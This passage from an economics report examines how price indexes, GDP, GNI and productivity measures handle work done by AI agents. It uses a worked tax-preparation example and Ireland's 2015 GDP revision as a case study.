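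None of these methods fully solves the new-goods problem, which is how to account for a product that nobody could buy before. Korinek and McKelvey cite an estimate by the economist Jerry Hausman that the US consumer price index for telecommunications rose about 2.3 percentage points a year too fast because it left out cell phone service. *Quality Adjustment at Scale* (Ehrlich, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2023) compares hedonic indexes with demand-based ones, which account for products entering and leaving the market and for changes in how much buyers like them. Demand-based indexes need data on purchases as well as prices charged, but the public data on agents are mostly list prices.

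### How tokens become 35 times cheaper in a year

Korinek and McKelvey's index falls most steeply. The dataset they use takes prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many companies' models, and sorts the models into tiers by performance. For each tier, they use the lowest price per million tokens from any company.

They then compare each month with the next in a Fisher index, the geometric mean of two price comparisons, one using the first month's purchases and the other the second month's. In an invented example, the cheapest price in a lower tier falls from $1.00 to $0.80 per million tokens, and buyers use 100 million tokens in both months. In a higher tier, the price falls from $10 to $7 per million tokens, and use doubles from 10 million to 20 million tokens. The first month's purchases cost $200 and would cost $150 at the new prices, a ratio of 0.75. The second month's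 purchases cost $220 and would have cost $300 at the old prices, a ratio of 0.73. The geometric mean is 0.74, so prices fell by about 26%.

The chained index is the product of the monthly ratios. Twelve months like the invented one would lower prices by 97%. Korinek and McKelvey find the same yearly decline for tokens from a model of given performance, which become about 35 times cheaper.

Newer models also write longer answers to the same benchmark questions. Answer length has been growing about 2.2-fold a year, so the price of an answer falls less than the price of a token. Dividing the 35-fold annual fall in token prices by 2.2 gives a 16-fold fall in the price of an answer, or 94% a year. Korinek and McKelvey use the price of an answer as the deflator for the real growth of their separate AI GDP.

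The method understates the fall in prices in one way and overstates it in another. A new top tier enters the index only in the month after it appears, so the index leaves out the benefit of being able to buy something previously unavailable. The index also assumes that buyers switch to the cheapest adequate model as soon as there is one, although Korinek and McKelvey note that people use overpowered models for simple tasks. A tax firm whose vendor never changes the model would see little of the 94% fall. The correction for length is also rough for agents, which may use most of their tokens on intermediate steps.

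### Why another index falls so much more slowly

Bontadini and colleagues estimate how fast the launch prices of leading models fall. They use 21 releases by five companies between March 2023 and March 2026 and average each model's input and output prices, which gives $45 per million tokens for GPT-4, the first in the series. They drop two outliers, give six models with unusually high launch prices a quarter of the normal weight, and fit a trend. The price falls 24.5% a year, or 38.5% a year when each price is divided by the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

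*Our AI work* (Haskel, 2026), a page by one of the draft's four economists, puts the quality-adjusted fall at 30%. This lower figure fits the draft's description of the scale better. Leading models score around 130 to 150 and gain up to 15 points a year, or roughly 10%. Dividing the price by scores that grow at that rate would turn a 24.5% fall into one of about 31%.

Even at a decline of 38.5% a year, the price falls by a factor of 1.6 annually, compared with 16 for Korinek and McKelvey. Much of the gap arises because the two estimates follow different models. Companies tend to launch each new leading model at a price not far below the last one, so a firm that always buys the newest pays only a little less each year, but a firm that needs only what last year's best model could do can switch to a much cheaper one.

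DeepSeek-R1 cost $1.37 per million tokens in January 2025, a thirty-third of GPT-4's launch price, and scored just below a leading model from the previous summer. Bontadini and colleagues exclude it because they regard the price as a newcomer's attempt to break into the market. That is defensible for measuring the trend in established companies' prices, but buyers could pay $1.37, and an index of the cheapest model in each tier is designed to capture such prices.

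Dividing by a benchmark score also causes a problem because the scale's zero point is set by convention. A model that scores 150 counts as 15% better than one that scores 130, but if all scores were 100 points lower, the same models would score 50 and 30, and the first would count as 67% better. Zhu's regression avoids this problem because adding a constant to every score leaves the month effects unchanged.

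*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026), published by the research organization Epoch AI in September 2026, also estimates the lowest cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, counting all the tokens that a model uses. In January 2025, answering a set of PhD-level science questions with 75% accuracy cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, it cost four hundredths of a cent. Across the five benchmarks, the cost falls about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The benchmarks cover math, science and games of skill, according to *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026).

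The average combines fast early declines with slower later ones. The cost of matching a given score falls 66% a quarter when a model first reaches it, but only 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. If so, a tax firm that uses agents for routine returns, which need no new abilities, should expect prices to fall more slowly than a firm that uses them for work that became possible last month.

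Earlier estimates vary even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which token prices at a fixed level of performance fell between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, and another in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold on one math benchmark and 3.2-fold on another.

Suppose the tax firm spends $60,000 on agents in each of two years. The last column of the table gives the second year's spending at the first year's prices under each index.

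| Index | Price it follows | Fall per year | Next year's $60,000 at this year's prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched-model | Each model's own list price | 7% | $64,000 |
| Bontadini and colleagues, raw | Leading models at launch | 24.5% | $79,000 |
| Bontadini and colleagues, adjusted | The same, divided by benchmark score | 38.5% | $98,000 |
| Zhu, hedonic | List prices at constant capability | 40% | $100,000 |
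| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a benchmark score | 92% | $780,000 |
| Korinek and McKelvey | Cheapest model in each tier, per answer | 94% | $960,000 |

Following the cheapest model does not explain the whole gap, because the lowest price Zhu found among models above the median capability of January 2025 fell only about 37% a year. Zhu's data start later than the others and use one official sales channel per company. For 56 models with usage data from OpenRouter, the marketplace behind Korinek and McKelvey's prices, Zhu's hedonic index fell 86% in 2025, and 95% when weighted by use. So the steepest estimates may partly reflect buyers who shop around. None of these indexes includes the discounts that large companies negotiate.

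### When the agents' deflator changes GDP

Much of the fifteen-fold disagreement about the volume of agents' work cancels out in real GDP. Suppose the domestic provider halves its fee to $30,000 for the same agents' work, and the tax firm still charges $200 a return. If statisticians notice the price cut, the firm's inputs are $60,000 at constant prices, its real value added is $940,000 and the provider's is $60,000. If they miss it, the firm's inputs appear to be $30,000, its real value added $970,000 and the provider's $30,000. Real GDP is $1 million in both cases. The error only makes the tax firm look more productive and the provider less productive.

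If the provider is abroad and statisticians miss the price cut, nothing offsets the mistake. They conclude that the firm imported half as many services and report real GDP of $970,000 when it should have stayed at $940,000, a false gain of 3.2%. The deflator also matters when households buy agents directly, when vendors export them, or when a long license counts as investment.

Korinek and McKelvey calculate that real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if all the measured improvement in AI had passed into final products. They present this as an upper bound, and the actual effect is far below it. The national accounts would show this extra growth only if the price indexes for tax returns, insurance policies and everything else made with AI also fell.

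### Benchmark scores and the value of work

Apart from the matched-model index and the raw launch prices, every figure in the table relies on benchmarks, which do not directly measure economic value. Korinek and McKelvey call the link between the two uncertain. According to a post about their work on the blog Conversable Economist, extra speed and power may be worth a lot to users up to a point and much less beyond it.

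The tax firm could easily be past that point. Suppose its vendor switches, at the same price, to a model that scores 20% higher on advanced mathematics, and simple returns get no better. Dividing the price by the score would make the agents' price fall by 17% and the firm's use of agents rise by 20%. Since the firm does no more returns than before, its productivity would appear to drop.

The hedonic method partly answers the objection because it infers the value of capability from the prices sellers can charge for it. In Zhu's regression, a model one standard deviation more capable cost about 2.2 times as much in the first 13 months covered and about 1.6 times as much in the last 13. The decline could mean that buyers cared less and less about extra capability, though stronger competition among the best models would have the same effect.

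Benchmarks can also understate the value of an improvement. If a return takes an agent 20 steps and it gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes only 36% of returns without an error. Raising the success rate per step to 99% looks like a small gain on a benchmark, but it increases the share of error-free returns to 82%.

Another problem is that models may have seen the test questions during training. Of the benchmarks linking older and newer models, nine could be checked, and Zhu found patterns consistent with this in six. Leaving out those six barely changed the ranking of models, with a correlation of 0.998 between the two versions. But it cut the estimated price fall from 40% a year to 29%, and from 59% to 32% under another treatment of measurement error. A hedonic index depends on the size of the quality differences between models as well as their order, so it can be unreliable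 even when the rankings agree.

Buyers of agents' work care most about the cost of a finished task, and Zhu could not establish that this cost has fallen after adjusting for quality. This does not contradict Roodman and Bye, because Zhu had token counts only from mid-2026, had to assume that each model had always used the same number of tokens, and could cover only 14 of the 87 models on which Epoch AI's result depends.

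Even a perfect index of token prices would be a poor deflator for tax returns, because the fee for the agents is only a small part of a return's price. Of the $116 the tax firm charges, $64 pays the remaining preparers, $40 is the firm's surplus and $12 goes to the provider. If the provider's fee fell 16-fold and the firm passed on the whole saving, a return would cost $104.75, about 10% less.

### Pricing the wage or the outcome

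Korinek and McKelvey expect the natural comparison to shift from last year's AI to the wages of the people who used to do the work. The tax firm paid six preparers $480,000 and now pays $60,000 for agents, so by that comparison the price of the work fell by 87.5% in the year of the switch. A matched-model index would miss the whole fall because the agents enter it as a new product.

The comparison assumes that the agents do everything the six preparers did. If the four who stayed now spend a total of 1,600 hours a year checking the agents' forms, at $40 an hour, the same work costs $124,000 and the fall is 74%. The wage can also change. If competition from agents pushes preparers' pay down from $80,000 to $60,000, agents become a third more expensive relative to people even though their fee hasn't changed. The wage is therefore a reasonable basis for bringing agents into an index, when there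 is no older agent to compare them with, but a poor one for tracking their price afterwards. Korinek and McKelvey themselves think that the price of AI services may fall more slowly, or even rise, once those services compete with people across the economy.

Some vendors already charge for results. Bontadini and colleagues give the example of Salesforce, a business software company that charges a fixed amount for each conversation its Agentforce agents complete. They propose dividing the cost per task by the share of real tasks that an agent can finish without help. If a vendor charges $2 per attempt and its agent's success rate rises from 50% to 80%, the cost per success falls 37.5%, from $4.00 to $2.50, even though the posted price stays the same.

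The adjustment would count the improvement twice if the vendor charged only for successes, because the price would already account for failures. Statisticians would also have to check what the vendor means by "completed", since a conversation also ends when a customer gives up.

Changes in the mix of tasks can also hide price falls. Suppose agents handle only easy complaints in the first year, at $1 each. In the second year, half of their complaints are hard ones, which used to cost $5. If both prices fall by 20%, to $0.80 and $4.00, the average price per complaint still rises from $1.00 to $2.40. Statisticians would have to track prices for easy and hard complaints separately, but vendors rarely publish prices by difficulty. Bontadini and colleagues leave building such an index to future work because no existing test of agents is broad and stable enough.

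The price of a tax return is easier to measure. A price collector could describe the same household each year, with two salaries, a mortgage and a child, and ask what a correct return for it costs, whether a person or software prepares it. Much of what agents produce, such as a marketing plan or a legal memo, has no equally clear standard of correctness.

### What statistical agencies do now

The Bureau of Labor Statistics designs its Producer Price Index, which tracks the prices businesses receive, to leave out changes in quality. According to Highfill and colleagues, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) deflates packaged software using that index for software publishers, with its own quality adjustment. The BEA's overall software price index fell by just 1.6% a year between 2002 and 2022. Zhu notes that the Bureau of Labor Statistics follows matched software products in the consumer price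 index without hedonic adjustment.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics does use hedonic methods for other products. Its paper on *hedonic price adjustment techniques* lists telephone, internet and television services and, since 2018, microprocessors. For microprocessors, the agency estimates price changes each quarter with a regression like Zhu's. For smartphones, it replaces the models in its sample twice a year, after manufacturers release new ones. A similar routine for AI models would at least bring new ones in quickly, but the agency would still have to judge how much better each new model is than the one it replaces.

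Official cloud prices have moved very differently from token prices. The US producer price index for data processing and hosting, which includes cloud computing, rose 3.2% in the year to August 2023, according to TechTarget's *Cloud pricing hits new mark amid multiple drivers*. The index covers far more than AI, so the rise doesn't refute the researchers' estimates, but deflating spending on agents with a similar index would make growth in volume look slow. In 2023 the BEA began supplementing the official index with quality-adjusted cloud prices from a private firm, 451 Research. The Bureau of Labor Statistics has also explored hedonic models for cloud services.

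Highfill and colleagues expected in early 2025 that the BEA would need private data for AI prices too, until government agencies collect their own. For now, the lack of government data affects a small part of the software market. Bontadini and colleagues estimate that 83% of global software revenue in 2025 came from products without AI features, for which existing methods work well enough. Where vendors add AI to an older product, statisticians could track the price difference between the versions with and without it, as Microsoft's published prices for its office software allow. But that would miss any improvement in the AI version.

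A benchmark-based deflator would also raise a question of control. A private organization produces the Epoch Capabilities Index as a research product, and Bontadini and colleagues point out that statistical agencies would have to agree with it on methods, governance and how often to update the index. AI companies would know which tests fed into the official price index, and they already have commercial reasons to do well on those tests.

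## What work by AI agents does GDP leave out?

Statisticians can adjust a price only if there is a sale, and agents can eliminate the sale. Suppose the tax firm's 5,000 client households stop paying $200 each and instead pay $12 each for an agent that prepares the return at home. Recorded spending falls from $1 million to $60,000. If the firm closes and its staff and owner find no other work, GDP falls by $940,000, even though the households file as many returns as before.

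The accounts record the $60,000 as household consumption. Households now do the tax preparation for themselves, so it falls outside the production boundary, like home cooking. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, point out that ordinary tax software had already reduced the use of paid preparers. Such shifts are much older than computers, since many American households had taken over the work of paid servants by the mid-20th century.

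GDP can recover, as it can after a price cut, if households spend the money they save on things that the former preparers help to make. If they spend all $940,000 this way, GDP shows no change, although households have both their tax returns and $940,000 of other things.

The effect on GDP also depends on how a household did its taxes before using the agent. GDP falls by $188 if the household used to pay the tax firm, but rises by $12 if it used to spend four hours a year filling in the forms itself, even though the agent does the same work in both cases.

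### When the agent is free

If the vendor charges nothing, even the $60,000 disappears. Free use is very common. Coyle and Poquiz cite spring 2025 figures showing that about 15.5 million of OpenAI's 400 million weekly users, or roughly 4%, paid for its standard plan.

National accounts value a service by what someone pays for it. When advertisers pay, the accounts treat the service as sold to them, as they have long done with broadcast television. An AI agent that was free to use and showed advertisements would therefore be an intermediate input for the companies that bought the advertisements. If the vendor instead gave the agent away to attract customers and spent $20,000 on electricity to run it, the power company's value added would rise by $20,000, the vendor's would fall by the same amount, and GDP would not change.

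Byrne and colleagues discuss an alternative that treats viewers as trading their attention for the service. It raises household consumption by what the service costs to produce and counts households as producing "ad-watching services" of equal value, which keeps the accounts in balance. Applied to print, broadcast and digital media in the US, this method raises the level of GDP by about 0.5% but adds less than a hundredth of a percentage point a year to productivity growth. The international rules would require a more explicit agreement between viewer and vendor before the exchange could count as barter.

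Coyle and Poquiz list three other ways to value free digital services: by the cost of providing them, the price of a paid version, or surveys of what users think they are worth. These can give very different estimates. For example, the free tax agent might cost its vendor $4 per return, while a paid version costs $12 and the average household would want $80 to go without it.

| How to value a free agent-made return | Per return | 5,000 returns |
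|---|---|---|
| What the household pays | $0 | $0 |
| What it costs the vendor | $4 | $20,000 |
| Price of the paid version | $12 | $60,000 |
| What the household would want to give it up | $80 | $400,000 |
| What the tax firm used to charge | $200 | $1,000,000 |

Valuing the free agent at the vendor's cost fits best with the rest of GDP, because national accountants already use costs when there is no price. The price of the paid version probably overstates the free agent's value, since many people use the free one because they did not think the paid one was worth $12.

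### Unpaid work at home

Agents also do things that households never bought, such as planning meals or comparing insurance policies. Coyle and Poquiz expect robots to take on physical chores next, and companies are already testing some in homes. The production boundary excludes this work too, partly to keep home cooks from counting as self-employed. That reason is weaker for agents, which can't become self-employed, so counting their work would not distort the unemployment rate.

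GDP already counts a household service that takes hardly any labor, because it includes the rent that homeowners would pay if they were tenants. But when a family buys a washing machine or car, accountants count the purchase as consumption and do not estimate a rent for its use. A home agent is closer to the washing machine, and any subscription fee for it already counts as consumption.

What households do with the time they save can affect GDP. Byrne and colleagues cite research on how washing machines and other appliances helped women take paid jobs, and the accounts recorded what those women earned. If an agent saves a parent three hours a week, GDP rises if the parent spends them on paid work, but not if the parent spends them playing soccer with the children. Americans aged 15 and over spend only about 15% of their time working, so most of their time is outside the market. Satellite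 accounts for households could cover the rest, but Coyle and Poquiz note that existing ones value home production mainly by the hours people put in, so an agent that halved those hours could appear to halve the output.

### Savings inside a firm

Many of the gains that Coyle and Poquiz describe are never sold. Qantas, for example, uses AI to plan flight routes that need less fuel. National accounts record what a firm buys and sells, because those transactions have prices, but not how the firm turns its purchases into what it sells.

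The savings still appear in the national accounts. If better routes save an airline $10 million of fuel and its ticket sales don't change, its value added rises by $10 million. If the fuel was imported, GDP rises by the same amount. If it came from domestic suppliers, their value added falls by that amount, and GDP grows only when the people and equipment they no longer need produce something else.

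Corrado (2025), in *Review of "Making AI Count"*, therefore expects total factor productivity (TFP) to capture the cost reductions from AI, as it did for earlier technologies. Coyle and Poquiz object that TFP is calculated as a remainder and reveals little about its causes. Both points are right, but only Corrado's is about whether the figures include the gain. The accounts do include savings inside firms, but mostly don't explain them.

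Coyle and Poquiz also warn that measured output may fall while people become better off, for instance if a chatbot correctly tells a patient that a visit to the doctor is unnecessary. They link this to "output-saving technical change", a term from Hulten and Nakamura's 2017 paper *Accounting for Growth in the Age of the Internet*. In that paper, the term covers only consumers who get more benefit from each dollar they spend, as the patient does. When a firm such as an airline uses less fuel, Hulten and Nakamura call it resource-saving change, which is ordinary TFP growth.

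Their basic equation is short:

growth in well-being = θ + growth in output per worker

θ is the rate at which consumers get better at turning spending into well-being, mainly because they have better information. If output per worker grows 1.5% and θ is 0.5%, well-being grows 2%. Suppose an agent finds a family a $900 vacation that suits them as well as the $1,000 one they would have booked. If they save the other $100, GDP is $100 lower and they have lost nothing. If they spend it, GDP is the same as before and they are better off.

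Hulten and Nakamura propose "expanded GDP", which is GDP plus what consumers would pay for this improvement, or (1 + θ) × GDP. Nobody can observe θ directly, so statisticians would have to infer it from surveys or estimates of demand. The equation also treats the improvement as costless. Agents use chips and electricity, so only the benefit beyond those costs would belong in θ.

### Public services

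Because statisticians value free public services at cost, the public tax office's measured output fell to $380,000 when it switched to agents. Valuing its returns at the tax firm's price of $200 each would give $1 million, but the accounts would then have to include $620,000 of income that the office never received.

The rule can also overstate output. If the office bought an agent system that raised its costs from $800,000 to $1.2 million, its output at current prices would rise by half, even if the system were useless.

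Counting tax returns avoids both errors but misses changes in what the service achieves. A poor family's return counts as one return whether the agent finds every tax credit the family is entitled to or none of them. Coyle and Poquiz argue that AI will mostly make public services more effective rather than increase their volume.

In the United States, this problem affects GDP more than the Bureau of Labor Statistics' main productivity series. Syverson (2016) notes in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* that the series leaves out government because measuring output by its inputs amounts to assuming that productivity barely changes. The series also omits farming and household-related output, and the three together make up about a quarter of GDP. If the public tax office switched to agents, GDP would fall but the series would not change.

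### GDP-B and the value of chatbots

Some economists want to publish a second figure, GDP-B, where B stands for benefits. It adds an estimate of consumer surplus, the difference between what something is worth to people and what they pay for it. Slides from ESCoE (2025), a British research center for economic statistics, outline the method. For a new good, the theory uses a reservation price, the price at which nobody would buy it. For free goods, researchers run online experiments that offer people money to give up a good, which they may actually have to do.

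Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, applied a version of this to AI chatbots. In March 2026 they asked about 1,900 American adults who use the tools whether they would give up all of them for a month in exchange for a sum of money. Each person saw one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers then fitted a curve to the answers:

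probability of accepting = Λ(α + β × ln(offer))

Λ is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The demand curve gives the share of users who would refuse each offer, and the area under it, up to an offer of $500, is the average value of a month's access, which came to $124.50. Multiplying by 115 million users and 12 months gives $172.3 billion a year. Worldwide consumer revenue from such tools was an estimated $14.2 billion in 2025.

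Half of users would have given up the tools for about $11, so most of the total comes from a minority who value them highly. The 12% who turned down $500 may value them at much more than the calculation allows. An earlier survey, described in slides posted by Ivey Business School, found a similar spread, with 44% of users willing to give up AI for a month for $1 and 12% refusing $400.

The estimate has other weaknesses. Nobody in the AI survey actually lost access, so careless answers had no consequences, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the results. Almost half of the respondents used AI at work, where some of its value is presumably already included in their employers' output. The survey also asked about AI tools in general, and the most common use was looking for information, so the estimate is weak evidence of the value of agents that complete whole tasks.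 Asking about a single month also suits agents badly, because a household whose agent does its taxes would want much more money to give it up in April than in August.

If the tax firm's former clients could go back to the firm, none of them would need more than $200 to give up a free agent for the year's return. GDP-B could therefore add back at most the $1 million drop in recorded spending.

Adding the $172 billion directly to GDP would also mix consumer surplus with market prices. GDP values a loaf of bread at its $5.00 price, even if a hungry buyer would have paid $20, so it leaves out that buyer's $15 surplus. If statisticians added the surplus from AI but not from bread, they would overstate AI's importance. The Stanford GDP-B team also asks people about everyday products such as coffee, which helps, but a consistent total would need a surplus estimate for nearly everything people buy.

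### The argument over missing growth

Many economists reply that GDP measures production and was never supposed to measure welfare. Syverson makes this point about consumer surplus, which GDP left out long before smartphones. On this view, a household that does its taxes with a free AI agent instead of a paid preparer is better off, but GDP should still fall because the market is producing less tax preparation.

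That answer is less satisfying when people use GDP to judge a technology's benefits. Economists debated this in the 2010s. US business-sector labor productivity grew about 3.25% a year from 1995 to 2004, but its annual growth rate then fell by more than 1.75 percentage points, just as free online services were spreading. Some suspected the statistics were missing the gains.

Byrne and colleagues tested whether measurement errors explain the US productivity slowdown after 2004. They corrected the price indexes for computers, communications equipment and software, and added intangible investment that the official accounts omit. They found many errors, but these had a larger effect before 2004, when the US produced more of its own computers, so the corrected slowdown was slightly worse than the official one.

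One estimate based on the time people spend online put the extra gains from free services at about $25 billion a year between 2002 and 2011, equal to about 0.3 percentage points of annual productivity growth. Byrne and colleagues think most of this should stay out of market productivity, because households produce the benefit by combining a purchase with their own time. When a family spends an afternoon playing soccer, for example, GDP counts the ball they bought but not the benefit they get from playing. They found that only improvements in internet access belonged in market output, and those added about 0.04 percentage points a year after 2004.

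Syverson examined the same puzzle in four ways. In an earlier version of his paper, he estimated that US output in 2015 would have been about $2.7 trillion higher without the productivity slowdown. The estimate in the published version, Syverson (2017), is $3 trillion or more.

- More than two dozen other rich countries slowed down too, and those that made or used more digital technology did not slow down more.
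- The largest estimate of consumer surplus from the internet was less than a third of the missing output, and most estimates were far smaller.
- If mismeasurement explained everything, labor productivity in the industries that make and service digital technology would have risen 363% in 11 years.
- Measured national income did exceed measured GDP, as it might if firms were paying workers to make free products, but this began in 1998 and came from profits rather than wages.

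None of the four is decisive alone, as Syverson says, but together they make it unlikely that mismeasurement is the main cause. Hulten and Nakamura are more cautious. In a VoxEU article, they estimate the value of selected internet applications at between $100 billion and $1 trillion and treat the question as open.

The debate established that an omission can explain a slowdown only if the omission is growing, and the same test applies to AI. Nguyen reports in *What is generative AI worth?* that the estimated surplus from AI tools rose from $116 billion in July 2025 to $183 billion in July 2026. That $67 billion increase is about 0.2% of US GDP, which is roughly $30 trillion. Consumers' gains so far are far too small to count as a structural shift, though the value that free and bundled AI leaves outside the accounts may become one. Brookings already describes that value as a structural shift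 rather than a marginal omission.

### Why agents might be different

Korinek and McKelvey accept the findings of Byrne and colleagues and of Syverson, and do not claim that AI distorts headline figures much today. They worry that AI, by replacing people, could remove the limit that human time has placed on such errors. An agent that prepares a family's tax return overnight, for example, uses almost none of the family's time.

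Replacing labor does not by itself make GDP wrong. GDP still counted the grain that combine harvesters cut, because farmers sold it. Agents will cause large omissions only if the work leaves the market, as when households use agents instead of hiring tax preparers, or if errors in price indexes cause real GDP to understate how much the work has grown. The first kind of omission will stay small if agents work mainly inside firms that sell their output.

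The argument would also be weaker if agents kept needing people to answer questions and check results, since human time would still be the limit, or if a gap remained between what AI can do and what it is worth to people. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that the quality-adjusted output of the US AI industry grew more than 2,000% in 2025. But the average value that users placed on AI tools rose only 27% between July 2025 and March 2026, and Nguyen reports that it then fell slightly by July, even though models kept improving. All of the growth in surplus over those four months came from growth in the number of users.

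Statisticians could check whether tax preparation is leaving the market. Paid preparers in the United States must sign the returns they complete, so the tax authority can count how many households have stopped using one. A large drop in returns signed by paid preparers, with no fall in the total number of returns, would be good evidence for Korinek and McKelvey's view. Few other tasks that households might hand to an agent, such as planning a trip or contesting a bill, leave a record like that.

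## What do output per worker and output per person mean when agents do the work?

GDP still counts work that stays in the market, like the tax firm's 5,000 returns. But people usually divide GDP by workers or hours to see how productive an economy is, and by population to see how well off it is. All three denominators cover only people. To calculate US labor productivity, the Department of Labor (2026) divides an index of real output by an index of the hours that employees, proprietors and unpaid family workers put in. Agents can raise the output index without adding to the hours index.

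### Why productivity rises and pay doesn't

The tax firm's ten preparers used to do 500 returns each. The four who remain do 1,250 each, for the same $80,000 a year. They may have become better at their jobs, but returns per preparer would be just as high if they hadn't.

A short identity connects productivity to pay:

pay per hour = output per hour × labor share

Before the firm had agents, its preparers worked 20,000 hours and produced $1 million of value added, or $50 an hour. They received 80% of that, which was $40 an hour. With agents, the firm and its domestic provider together still add $1 million, but the preparers work only 8,000 hours, so value added is $125 per hour of their work. They receive 32% of that, which is again $40, because hourly pay rises in step with productivity only when the labor share holds steady.

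Output per person has an identity too:

output per person = output per hour × hours per person

Suppose the economy consists of the ten preparers and one owner, who owns both the firm and the provider and does no paid work. GDP per person is about $90,900 both before and after the switch. Output per hour becomes two and a half times as high, but paid hours per person fall from 1,818 to 727 a year.

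Output per worker can be higher even when the outcome is worse. If the six former preparers stay out of work, output per worker rises 150%, from $100,000 to $250,000. If each of them finds a job that adds $80,000 of value, output per worker rises only 48%, to $148,000, although the ten people together produce $1.48 million instead of $1 million.

Hours are a safer denominator than workers. If the firm had kept all ten preparers and cut their hours to 16 a week, each would still do 500 returns a year, and output per worker would not change.

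### When hardly anyone works

The table shows the firm and its provider as agents take over the remaining work, assuming the price of a return stays at $200 and pay stays at $40 an hour.

| Preparers' hours per year | Output per hour | Wages | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | $50 | $800,000 | 80% |
| 8,000 | $125 | $320,000 | 32% |
| 2,000 | $500 | $80,000 | 8% |
| 200 | $5,000 | $8,000 | 0.8% |
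| 0 | undefined | $0 | 0% |

For the same output, output per hour grows without limit as human hours approach zero, and its growth becomes a poorer measure of the gain. Cutting hours from 20,000 to 8,000 multiplies output per hour by 2.5 and saves $480,000 in wages, while cutting them from 2,000 to 200 multiplies it by ten but saves $72,000.

Small errors in counting hours also start to matter. If the owner spends 100 hours a year on the business and no survey records them, measured output per hour is 0.5% too high in the first row and 50% too high in the fourth.

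A whole economy is unlikely to reach the last row, because people who lose one kind of work usually look for another. But an industry could get close, and its productivity growth would then mostly reflect how few people were left in it.

### Income that leaves the country

GDP per person divides by the whole population, so its denominator doesn't shrink toward zero when people stop working. It describes residents' average income only if they receive the income from production.

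Suppose the owner of both the firm and the provider lives abroad. The ten preparers are then the whole population, and GDP per person is $100,000 both before and after the switch to agents. Gross national income (GNI) is GDP plus income residents receive from abroad, minus income that goes to nonresidents. The switch raises the income going to the foreign owner from $200,000 to $680,000, so GNI per person falls from $80,000 to $32,000.

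Owning foreign companies can also raise a country's income above its GDP. If the tax firm rents its agents from a foreign company for $60,000, GDP is $940,000. But if the country's residents own that company and the whole fee is profit, GNI is $1 million.

### Income that only replaces worn-out machines

Some of the income from agents' work has to pay for replacing chips and models. Suppose a provider with no staff spends $300,000 on servers and a model, and earns $150,000 a year from them after paying for electricity. If the servers and model last three years and lose value evenly, they depreciate by $100,000 a year. Net domestic product is GDP minus depreciation, and net national income is GNI minus depreciation.

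| Annual effect of the provider's business | Resident owner | Foreign owner |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | +$150,000 | +$150,000 |
| GNI | +$150,000 | +$100,000 |
| Net domestic product | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| Net national income | +$50,000 | $0 |

The host country's GNI looks wrong when the owner is foreign, because residents get nothing from the business. Accountants subtract only the owner's profit after depreciation, $50,000, so the other $100,000 stays in GNI even though it just replaces the owner's equipment.

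Net figures depend on how long accountants assume equipment lasts. British accountants assume the same service life for data center servers as for other computer hardware, according to the ONS. If that life were five years but AI servers lasted three, the estimated wear in the example would be $60,000 a year, and net domestic product would be $40,000 too high each year until the servers failed.

### Ireland in 2015

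Ireland has already been through a large version of this. In July 2016, Irish statisticians raised their estimate of real GDP growth in 2015 from 7.8% to 26.3%, as the government reported in MerrionStreet's *Significant GNP increase in 2015* (2016). The Central Statistics Office's follow-up press statement, *Ireland's Economic Growth Figures* (2016), called the increase unprecedented among OECD economies and defended it as the result of the international rules. Eurostat's *Irish GDP revision* (2016) accepted the new figure as plausible and attributed it to a few large companies that had relocated to Ireland. *Irish GDP Growth in 2015* (Khder, Montornès and Ragache, 2020) gives a slightly lower figure of 25.6%.

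The companies had moved about €300 billion of assets, mostly intellectual property, onto Irish balance sheets. The move did not affect GDP, but the income from the assets did. Irish subsidiaries now owned products that contractors made for them abroad, and accountants record the sale of such a product as an Irish export even if it never passes through Ireland. Before the move, Irish companies had paid foreign parts of their groups to use the intellectual property, which offset much of the export income. The move made those payments unnecessary. The trade surplus rose from €35 billion to €80 billion in a year.

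Employment rose 2.3%, while real GDP per employed person rose about 23%. Khder and colleagues found no matching rise in physical capital or household income.

GNI should have excluded the foreign owners' profits, but it still rose by about a quarter at current prices. As in the provider example, accountants deducted the wear on the relocated property before subtracting those profits, so an amount equal to that wear stayed in Irish income. An expert group therefore recommended a new measure, modified GNI (GNI*). It subtracts the wear on imported intellectual property (€25.0 billion in 2015), the wear on aircraft that leasing companies own (€4.6 billion), and the income of companies that have moved their headquarters to Ireland (€4.7 billion). The table uses the first published estimates, from the Central Statistics Office's *NIE 2016 Frequently Asked Questions*.

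| Billions of euros, current prices | 2014 | 2015 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 194.5 | 262.0 | +34.7% |
| GNI | 165.9 | 207.2 | +24.9% |
| Modified GNI | 154.5 | 172.9 | +11.9% |
| Net national income | 136 | 150 | +10.3% |

(These changes include inflation, which is why GDP growth is higher than the 26% above.)

The choice of denominator immediately affected Ireland's debt ratio. Government debt barely changed in 2015, but its ratio to GDP fell from 104.5% to 76.9%, while its ratio to modified GNI fell only from 131.6% to 116.5%.

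Modified GNI has been less stable than GDP because it depends on depreciation, which statisticians have to estimate. The Central Statistics Office revised modified GNI growth for 2015 from 11.9% to 8.6%. A later release implies 9.4%, with €30.1 billion of depreciation on intellectual property instead of €25.0 billion. All three growth figures are still far closer than GDP growth to what happened to Irish jobs and shops.

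The gap persisted in 2025, when modified GNI was €334 billion, or 55.4% of a GDP of €602 billion, according to the Central Statistics Office's *GNI\* and De-Globalised Results*.

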